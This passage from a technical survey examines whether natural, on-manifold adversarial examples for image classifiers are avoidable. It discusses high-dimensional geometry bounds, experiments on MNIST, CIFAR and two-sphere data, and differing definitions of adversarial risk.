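Xiao, Yang and colleagues claim in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They ran a pixel attack and a latent-space attack against the same networks, again with generators that take the class into account. The table gives each network's accuracy with and without attacks, first after normal training and then after training on pixel attacks. MNIST is another set of handwritten digits.

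| Dataset | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, pixel attack | Normal training, latent attack | Trained on pixel attacks, pixel attack | Trained on pixel attacks, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

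The claim goes further than these results support. Against normally trained networks, the latent attack is stronger only on the two CIFAR datasets. It is much stronger on all four datasets against networks trained on pixel attacks, but that training was only meant to protect against pixel noise.

The comparison also depends on how large a change each attack is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and the latent attack had a limit of 0.1 in latent space. These limits can't be converted into each other, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their latent changes can move an image a long way in pixel space. On MNIST they allowed a latent change of 1, while Stutz and colleagues allowed 0.3 in a different latent space. A higher limit makes either attack more successful, so the table can't show which kind of error is more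 common.

A more serious problem is that the generators for the CIFAR datasets were poor. Xiao and colleagues report that even a small latent change blurred the CIFAR-10 images. The data source might never produce such blurred images, and if so, a network's errors on them aren't on-manifold.

Training results suggest the same. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on latent attacks, accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where they used StyleGAN, a more powerful generator, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.1%. On-manifold adversarial training seems to raise accuracy when the generator is good and lower it when the generator is bad. Even good generators have gaps, though. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) shows that a straight path through the latent space of StyleGAN2, a later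 version of StyleGAN, can pass through warped images of no clear class.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a comparison that needs no generator and limits both attacks to the same size. They calculated the directions in pixel space along which the training images of a class vary most and least. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 12% when the pixel attack was restricted to the 500 most variable of the 3,072 directions, and to 22% when it was restricted to the 500 least variable. This is good evidence that networks are vulnerable in directions in which real images differ. But a flat, 500-dimensional space only roughly approximates a thin, curved manifold. Most points in it are blends that no camera would produce, so these attacks may leave the manifold too.

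In the same experiments, training on attacks along the 100 most variable directions gave the best accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, 96.2%. Training on attacks along the least variable directions did no better than normal training. These results agree with Stutz and colleagues, but the gain may be small. Xiao and colleagues list an accuracy of 92.1% for the normally trained network and 95.7% for the one trained on pixel attacks. These two figures look swapped, because training on pixel attacks usually lowers accuracy. If they are, the gain on CIFAR-10 is only half a percentage point. Training along the most variable directions gave no gain on CIFAR-100.

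The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Xiao and colleagues didn't vary the number of training images, so they couldn't test whether on-manifold errors become rarer as the test error falls. Their mathematical model even supports the view that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. In the model, the images of each class follow a bell curve inside a flat subspace with $q$ dimensions. A step out of the subspace raises the loss without limit, because images there have zero probability, while a step within it raises the loss by a finite amount that grows with $q$. An attack that maximises the loss will therefore leave the subspace and miss the errors inside it.

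### Newer generative models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, would be an obvious replacement for the VAE-GANs. Stutz and colleagues have published their code, but nobody seems to have repeated their main experiment with a diffusion model.

The closest work is *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), which trains detectors to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Its attack alters a diffusion model's initial noise until the detector misclassifies the resulting image, and the detector is then trained on such images. This improved generalisation substantially more than training on pixel attacks did. The result supports on-manifold adversarial training, but the task is unusually favourable to it, because the output is AI-generated whatever the initial noise, so the label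 stays correct. A search that starts from a photograph of a cat could produce an image that no longer shows a cat, which would make the label wrong.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a pretrained diffusion model for changes that also fool other classifiers. It studies how to make attacks stronger and doesn't test whether they succeed less often as test error falls.

### Whether the errors could disappear completely

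Stutz and colleagues have good evidence that on-manifold errors become rarer as a network learns from more images, though the evidence covers only fairly simple classes and training sets of up to 40,000 images. With more images, the error rate may fall to zero or level off above it. To reach zero, a network would have to match the true class boundary exactly wherever the source produces images. A finite training set will rarely determine the boundary that precisely, and any remaining difference leaves a strip of misclassified images for an attacker to find.

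On-manifold errors could reach zero even if labels overlap, because Stutz and colleagues only count changed images whose original label is still the most probable. The test error, however, can't fall below the Bayes error. On a dataset with a lot of overlap, a network could in principle have no on-manifold adversarial examples and still misclassify many test images. Malinin and Gales call these remaining errors unavoidable. For such a dataset, the points in a plot of attack success against test error would approach zero success at the Bayes error instead of at zero test error. Letters and digits probably overlap too little for this to be visible.

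## The case that high-dimensional geometry puts most images near an error

Even a network that has learned its task well usually gets a small fraction of images wrong. In a space of many dimensions, it may be impossible for most other images to be far from these errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed this as an explanation for why accurate models can have an error close to nearly every image, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). The explanation is compatible with the other two. It assumes that the classifier makes some errors, which could come from overlapping labels or incomplete learning, and concerns only how far other images are from them.

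### How a few errors can be close to most images

Suppose a generative model produces each image from $d$ independent latent variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets a fraction $m$ of the images wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other images when they all lie on one side of a flat cut through the latent space, for example where the first variable is below some value. If $m$ is 1%, the cut is at $-2.33$, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Even with this arrangement, half of all images have a negative first variable and so lie within 2.33 of an error in the latent space.

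Any other arrangement brings the errors at least as close. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. If a set $A$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, and $A_\eta$ contains every point within distance $\eta$ of it, then

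$$P(A_\eta)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\eta).$$

If the set of errors has probability $m$, then $a=\Phi^{-1}(m)$, which is negative when $m$ is below one half. Setting $\eta=-\Phi^{-1}(m)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$, so at least half of all points lie within $-\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. At least a fraction $1-m$ of points lie within twice that distance.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this result, but it determines which distances count as short. A random latent vector has a length of about $\sqrt d$, or 31.6 in 1,000 dimensions, and two random vectors are about 45 apart. A step of 2.33 is only 7% of the typical length. If the step is spread evenly over all the variables, each changes by 0.07 standard deviations, much less than the 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues allowed in their attacks. In one dimension, the same step would be nearly three times the typical length.

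Lowering the error rate helps little. At one error in a million, half of all points lie within 4.75 of an error, and at one in a billion, within 6.0, which is still less than a fifth of the typical length in 1,000 dimensions. The guarantee disappears only when the error rate is exactly zero. This behaviour is called concentration of measure, which means that most of the probability lies close to every set that isn't extremely small.

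### Two spheres with certain labels

Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with a known data manifold. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to identify which sphere each point is on. A point's distance from the centre determines its label, so the Bayes error is zero and Malinin and Gales's argument doesn't apply. The spheres don't touch, so there is also no true class boundary for errors to lie near.

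They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by following the gradient of the loss, as in a pixel attack. After each step they rescaled the vector to its original length, so the point stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the same search found no errors, although it could have missed some.

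On a sphere, the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface is near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches most of the way there. If $p$ is the accuracy on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit would take an error rate below two in a million. At one error in ten million the limit is 0.23, so a distance of 0.18 is unremarkable even for a network this accurate. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. In every network whose error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the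 theoretical maximum.

However, the geometry doesn't produce the errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It labels every point correctly if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, which requires each of 500 coefficients to lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range and the network made no errors. After one million, 325 were outside it, but the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, and its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point extends a little in every direction, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can rotate the point towards the directions whose coefficients are out of range until they no longer cancel out and the network misclassifies it.

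This is consistent with the claim by Stutz and colleagues that a suitable model with enough data can eliminate on-manifold errors, but it also shows how hard the last errors are to eliminate. When Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss improved, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. This can happen because training lowers the average loss, which very rare errors barely affect.

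### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues proved a limit that applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts changes of label instead of errors. A generator $g$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $x=g(z)$, and a classifier $f$ labels the image. The in-distribution robustness of $x$ is the distance to the nearest image from the same generator that gets a different label:

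$$r_{\text{in}}(x)=\min_r \|g(z+r)-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(z+r))\ne f(x).$$

The result also depends on how smooth the generator is. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a latent step, so a step of length $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. Let $p_i$ be the share of images that get label $i$, and let $a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$. For any classifier with $K$ labels, Theorem 1 then gives

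$$P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\eta/L\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big].$$

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality once for each label. The latent points not labelled $i$ form a set of probability $\Phi(a_i)$. Widening this set by $\eta/L$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(a_i+\eta/L)$, and the added points all have label $i$ and a differently labelled neighbour within distance $\eta/L$. Summing these gains over the labels gives the theorem. Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for generators that satisfy a weaker smoothness condition.

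If no label covers more than half of the images, the right-hand side is at least $1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$. For $\eta=2L$ this is 0.83, so a change of size $2L$ is enough to alter the label of more than 80% of images. To judge whether $2L$ is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With 1,000 latent dimensions and $L=1$, the change has size 2 and a typical image has length about 31.6. If the generator were much less smooth, with $L=15$ for example, the change would be about as large as the image and the theorem would be uninteresting.

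More labels make the limit stricter. With $L=1$ and two equally common labels, at least 68% of images are within distance 1 of a change of label, and with ten labels at least 89% are. The shape of the regions matters too. For two equally common labels, a flat boundary in the latent space keeps images as far from a change of label as possible. If the two labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard in 100 dimensions, a latent step of 0.01 can change the label of at least 63% of points, compared with 0.8% for one flat boundary.

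Combining classifiers does not easily avoid these errors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classifiers disagree on only a small fraction $\delta$ of images, many images have a single small on-manifold change that alters both labels. The guaranteed fraction of such images is only $2\delta$ lower than for one classifier. At $\delta=2\%$ and a change of size $2L$, it is still at least 79%.

These label changes need not be mistakes, since even a perfect classifier changes labels somewhere. The theorem only implies that in high dimensions most images would be near a point where the label changes. It does not bound how many of the new labels are wrong. To bound real errors, the isoperimetric inequality must be applied to the set of errors, and it gives no useful bound for a perfect classifier because that set is empty.

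The theorem also covers human vision, since a person who labels pictures is also a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't alter people's answers, a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can't describe natural images. They suggest that the true process may have fewer dimensions or be less smooth, as it would be if each class had its own generator, as in Stutz and colleagues' VAE-GANs. The theorem gives no reason to expect a search within a single class to find a change of label.

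#### What the theorem predicts for house numbers and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained an early type of image generator with 100 latent variables for each dataset. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or image. No classifier can exceed the distances in the rows marked "limit", assuming the generator describes the data.

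| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Distance in latent space | On-manifold distance in pixel space | Distance in any pixel direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, limit | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
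| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained on pixel attacks | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the limit is the same for both datasets because it depends only on the number of dimensions and the ten equally common classes. The SVHN networks come within a factor of three of it, and the CIFAR-10 networks within a factor of four to seven. The gap is much wider in pixel space, where changes of label are about 11 times closer than the theorem requires on SVHN and 12 to 21 times closer on CIFAR-10. Some of this gap comes from cautious estimates of the generator's smoothness, but the theorem leaves much of the networks' sensitivity unexplained.

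The last column also includes off-manifold changes, which are easier to find. Fawzi and colleagues describe a simple defense against them, which is replacing every input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image. They prove that an attacker then needs a pixel change at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold change. With a perfect generator and an exact search for the nearest image, off-manifold attacks would therefore be only slightly stronger than on-manifold ones, and any remaining limit on robustness would come from the manifold itself.

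### Whether real images are spread out enough

The Gaussian latent space is an assumption, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without it. They scale all pixel values to between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some limit $U$, where $U=1$ means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier assigns this class at most half of the cube. For a random image from the class, the classifier gets it wrong, or there is an image within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ that gets a different label, with probability at least

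$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The exponent follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

For an evenly spread class, a change of length 1 is enough to reach an error in more than 99% of cases. This is a small change, since the cube for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, has a diagonal of about 55. But if each pixel value varies over only half its range, the class fills a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no information until $\epsilon$ reaches about 26, which is almost the full diagonal of the region that contains the class. On a data manifold of lower dimension than the pixel space, the density is infinite and the bound gives no information at any distance. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the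 manifold with a little random noise, but this adds images that the source wouldn't produce.

Shafahi and colleagues accept that the limit depends on the data, the permitted change and how that change is measured, and they call the question of inevitability "ill-posed". Whether geometry explains the errors of real classifiers therefore depends on how real images are distributed. Their theorem also does not apply to a classifier that may abstain.

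Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure this directly. They asked how few images can lie near a set of errors of a given size. For a data distribution $\mu$, an error rate of at least $\alpha$ and a permitted change $\epsilon$, the answer is

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\epsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\},$$

where $E$ is the set of errors and $E_\epsilon$ contains everything within $\epsilon$ of it. No classifier with that error rate can have a lower error rate under attack. To look for a favourable set $E$, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. They then checked on test images how far the errors spread when each pixel could change by up to $\epsilon$.

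On CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 5.9% of test images that grew to only 18.1% when pixels could change by up to 8/255. In the Gaussian example, the errors could spread from 1% to half of all points. They also built a set with an error rate closer to that of a network trained on pixel attacks. The network misclassified 12.7% of images without an attack and 53.0% with one, while the set grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the results were much closer, at 10.7% for a trained network and 8.3% for the constructed set. But when they instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to 1.5, attacks fooled one of the best networks on 20% of digits, while the constructed set grew to only 2.1%.

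Mahloujifar and colleagues searched only among fairly simple sets, so the true minimum could be lower, which would leave even more of the networks' vulnerability unexplained. Their sets also include off-manifold errors, so counting only the on-manifold errors in the same sets could not give a higher figure. The main weakness is that they measured sets of errors rather than trained classifiers, and it might be impossible to train a network that makes mistakes only outside these boxes. The measurements show that geometry doesn't force today's networks to be as vulnerable as they are, but they don't show how to train a less vulnerable one.

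Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar result in a small test on MNIST. They found a set that contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. A trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors that were on average 1.3 away. Spheres extend equally in all directions, but handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others. Errors at the far end of a direction in which digits vary a lot are far from most digits. In one direction with little variation, a set that contained only 0.01% of the digits was on average 0.084 away.

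### When robust classifiers exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which data allow a robust classifier. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is the phenomenon that rules out robust classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", meaning that nearly all of a class lies in a region of very small volume.

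Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires localisation. If a classifier's error rate stays below $\delta$ under every change of length $\epsilon$, then at least one class has a fraction $1-\delta$ of its images in a region of volume at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the inputs that get that class's label. Removing a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ from the surface of a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume, and the images that are safe from attack have to fit into what remains.

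For a robust classifier to exist, the classes must be far enough apart as well as localised, because two localised classes could occupy the same small region. Suppose each class has a region containing all but a fraction $\delta$ of its images, and at most a fraction $\gamma$ of any class lies within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' regions. Then there is a classifier whose error rate under attack is at most $\delta+\gamma$. The construction gives each region's label to everything within $\epsilon$ of it and resolves any overlaps between these enlarged regions. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise pictures reliably despite small changes, and take this as a sign that natural images are localised.

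The two-sphere task meets these conditions. The spheres have zero volume and are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that checks whether a vector is longer than 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on 50 million points still had on-manifold errors close to most points. Pal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but they acknowledge that training may not find it. The theorem also doesn't help when labels overlap, because two classes that share images have no distance between them.

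Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they aligned a box with the directions in which the images vary and calculated its volume. For the seeds, the average side of the box (the geometric mean) shrank from 45% of the pixel range at 32 by 32 pixels to 5% at 96 by 96. Classes this compact make Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative at the sizes of change that matter in practice. The exact figures are doubtful, though, because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed. They had to make 100 altered copies of each photograph to fill a space of 27,648 dimensions, and a wider range of photographs might need a much larger box.

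Attacks became easier at higher resolution anyway. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, with several designs and defences, on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They then measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mean squared change per pixel for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated ones. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total Euclidean length of the change still grew, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, but it grew more slowly than the length of the images themselves.

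A thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that high dimension alone doesn't put images near errors. Enlarging every MNIST digit by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels raises the number of dimensions but leaves the best achievable robustness, relative to the image's length as a vector, unchanged. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but the robustness of networks trained on pixel attacks scaled as the theory predicts.

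Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, but a similar argument applies. A classifier could shrink a large photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels and then label the small version. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a change, so by that measure this classifier would be at least as hard to fool as one that works on the small images. It would lose some accuracy. The falling figures therefore probably reflect how the networks learn rather than a limit imposed by high-dimensional geometry. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. Their attacks could change pixels in any direction, so the results bear only indirectly on natural adversarial examples.

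## What counts as an error when the true class can change

Suppose someone alters a sloppy "5" until it looks more like a "6", and the classifier answers "6". This is an error if the correct label is that of the original image, but not if it depends on what the altered image looks like. Researchers use both standards. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that adversarial risk, roughly a classifier's error rate under attack, has no agreed definition. Whether natural adversarial examples are avoidable depends a good deal on the definition.

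### Three definitions and one example

Let $x$ be an image with label $y$, let $x'$ be a changed version within the permitted distance, and let $f$ be the classifier. Three definitions are common:

- Under the fixed-label definition, the classifier makes an error if $f(x')\neq y$. The original label remains the right answer whatever the change does to the image.
- Under the changed-answer definition, the attack succeeds if $f(x')\neq f(x)$, whether or not either answer is right.
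- Under the true-label definition, the classifier makes an error if $f(x')\neq y$ although $y$ is still the most probable label for the changed image, so that $p(y\mid x')>p(c\mid x')$ for every other label $c$. This is the definition that Stutz and colleagues use.

The two bell curves from earlier show how much the choice matters. One number $x$ describes each image, with mean $-1$ in class minus and $+1$ in class plus, and the Bayes classifier labels an image "plus" whenever $x$ is positive. Suppose an attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.5.

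Under the fixed-label definition, a plus image is lost if the attacker can push it below zero, which is possible whenever $x$ is below 0.5. That is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the probability is

$$\Phi(-0.5)=0.309 .$$

By symmetry, the figure is the same for minus images. The 30.9% consists of the 15.9% of images that the Bayes classifier gets wrong without an attack and the 15.0% that it gets right but that lie within 0.5 of the boundary. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the second part the boundary risk.

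Under the changed-answer definition, the attack succeeds on every image between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. For either class the share is

$$\Phi(-0.5)-\Phi(-1.5)=0.309-0.067=0.242 .$$

In more than a third of these cases (9.2% of all images) the attack turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Under the true-label definition the Bayes classifier makes no errors at all, because it always gives the most probable label.

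The table adds two worse classifiers for comparison. One switches to "plus" at 0.5 instead of 0, and the other always answers "minus".

| Classifier | Error rate without an attack | Fixed label | Changed answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, switches at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.5 | 18.8% | 32.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| Always answers "minus" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 46.7% |

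The 21.7% comes from the strip between 0 and 0.5, where "plus" is the better label but the second classifier outputs "minus". An attacker can move any plus image between $-0.5$ and 1 into that strip. This causes errors on 43.3% of plus images and no minus images, so the average over the two classes is 21.7%.

The changed-answer column is a poor way to rank the classifiers, and a low figure in it is not evidence of accuracy. The useless classifier gets a perfect score, and the one with the misplaced boundary does slightly better than the Bayes classifier because fewer images lie near its boundary.

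Some errors are unavoidable under the fixed-label definition. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives a condition that the best classifier under this definition must satisfy when images vary along one dimension. Where the classifier switches from "minus" to "plus", the density of plus images a distance $\epsilon$ above the switch must equal the density of minus images a distance $\epsilon$ below it. For the bell curves with $\epsilon=0.5$, this happens only at $x=0$, which gives an error rate of 30.9%. The only other candidates give every image the same label and are wrong half the time, so no fixed classifier can have an error rate below 30.9%. If the attacker can change $x$ by 1 or more, no fixed classifier can be right more than half the time, although the Bayes classifier is right on 84% of unmodified images.

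Under the true-label definition, the claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable is false. But this follows from the definition alone, and the definition leaves out the 15.9% of unmodified images that the Bayes classifier misclassifies.

### Who uses which definition

Most theoretical work uses the fixed-label definition. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still gives a classifier a penalty of 1 whenever an attacker can move a point into the opposite class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* likewise requires a classifier to keep the original label throughout an image's neighbourhood, so its upper limit applies to fixed-label accuracy.

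A practical reason to use the original label is that it is always available. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that comparing the classifier's answer with the true class of the changed image is usually impossible, since nobody has labelled that image.

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about generators and Malinin and Gales's description of natural adversarial attacks both use the changed-answer definition. Malinin and Gales then discuss errors that nobody can prevent, which only makes sense if some label is correct. Their conclusion holds for overlapping classes with the fixed label but not with the true label.

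#### The case against keeping the original label

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) object that the fixed-label definition counts it as an error when a classifier changes its answer where the true class changes. They argue that this definition led some researchers to conclude that accuracy and robustness conflict.

Their replacement compares the classifier with a reference classifier $g$, which for pictures could be human vision. A change is adversarial only if the reference gives the same label before and after it, and the classifier agrees with the reference before the change but not after. Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, the conflict disappears. Whatever weight $\lambda\ge0$ one puts on robustness, any classifier that minimises

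$$\text{ordinary error}+\lambda\times\text{adversarial error}$$

is itself a Bayes classifier.

They also showed that the older definition gives the same result if the Bayes classifier satisfies a margin condition: practically no image lies within the permitted distance of a point where the classifier's answer changes. Their example has two squares of side 2, with a gap of 2 between them. The label is "plus" with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square. The Bayes error is 30%, but attacks of up to size 1 add nothing to it, because no image can reach the other half of the plane. So accuracy and robustness can conflict only if some images lie close to the true class boundary, and overlapping labels alone do not create a conflict.

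The bell curves have such images and fail the margin condition for every permitted change. Suggala and colleagues prove that in this situation some other classifier scores better than the Bayes classifier when $\lambda$ is large enough. With changes of up to 0.5, the Bayes classifier scores $0.159+0.150\lambda$, while a classifier that ignores the image and always answers "minus" scores 0.5. Lower scores are better, so the second classifier is preferred once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.3.

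Ordinary training may still fail to find a robust classifier. In one of Suggala and colleagues' examples, only a few of many features determine the class, but a classifier puts a tiny weight on each of the irrelevant ones. Its error rate is within two percentage points of the minimum, yet small changes to the irrelevant features, which don't alter the true class, fool it on at least 95% of points.

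*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) separates cases by whether the classifier is a Bayes classifier and whether the data cover the whole input space. If the data lie on a line in a plane, two classifiers can both be perfect on the line and disagree elsewhere, so even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples off the line. If the data cover the whole plane, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples, but any other classifier may have some where its boundary differs from the true one. If the two classes are far enough apart, though, a slightly misplaced boundary may be out of an attacker's reach. Natural adversarial examples lie on the data manifold (here, the line) by definition, so the off-the-line case doesn't apply to them.

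#### Limiting the change instead

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, keep the original label but let the permitted distance vary from image to image. A classifier should give the same answer around an image for as far as the Bayes classifier does, and no further. The Bayes classifier then has only its ordinary errors, 15.9% for the bell curves, which the true-label definition doesn't count.

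Using one distance for all images can give very poor results. Chowdhury and Urner construct a source with certain, well-separated labels in which a distance only slightly too large makes the best robust classifier disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all images. If the distance is instead small enough for the closest pair of classes, the robustness requirement is too weak where the classes are far apart.

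Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real data, they suggest giving each training image a neighbourhood with a radius of up to half the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. Neighbourhoods of this size can overlap only if their images have the same label. Where a "4" and a "9" are nearly identical, their neighbourhoods are tiny, which seems right.

#### Natural attacks as visible ones

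Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead call an attack natural, or on-manifold, if a person can perceive it. They compare the boundary that people would draw between the classes with the one that the network has learned. The two nearly coincide within the data, so an on-manifold change that crosses one tends to cross the other. They accept that even a perfect human judge would then be prone to misclassify the image, which is an error only under the fixed-label definition.

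The definition combines being visible, being on the manifold and changing the class, which don't always occur together. The dimmed stroke that made LeNet read a "5" as a "3" was visible, but the digit remained a "5". The distinction between these properties hardly arises in the mathematical model, because the images form well-separated clusters and it can be proved that the trained network almost certainly labels any typical image from a cluster correctly. The model therefore leaves out most of the avoidable on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues studied.

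### Whether small changes really alter the class

If permitted changes never altered the true class, the fixed-label and true-label definitions would agree on every image whose original label was the most probable one, so the choice between them would matter much less. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study in which changes of about 0.1 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) did alter the true class on CIFAR-10, but they left open whether the smaller changes that researchers normally allow can do so.

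Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change the true class of images. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a program searched slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes for the most similar one, then used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

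With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a usual limit for MNIST, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. With changes of up to 0.4, these rates rose to 37% and 88%. When the limit was instead on the number of pixels changed, the program succeeded on 55% of digits, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so ambiguity in the originals can't explain these results.

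Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched 12% of the time. The guarantee is valid, but it only covers accuracy measured against the original label, which was often wrong for the altered digits.

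Networks trained to resist attacks did worse than an ordinary one. On the program's successful examples with changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched the people's labels in 33% of cases, and a network trained on pixel attacks of that size matched them in none.

The true-label definition also misses this kind of mistake, where the class changes and the answer doesn't, because Stutz and colleagues disregard images whose class has changed. In the bell-curve example, an attacker can move a minus image from $-0.1$ to $0.3$, where "plus" is more likely, and the classifier that switches at 0.5 will still answer "minus". Including such cases raises that classifier's figure from 21.7% to 35.9%, while the Bayes classifier's figure stays at zero.

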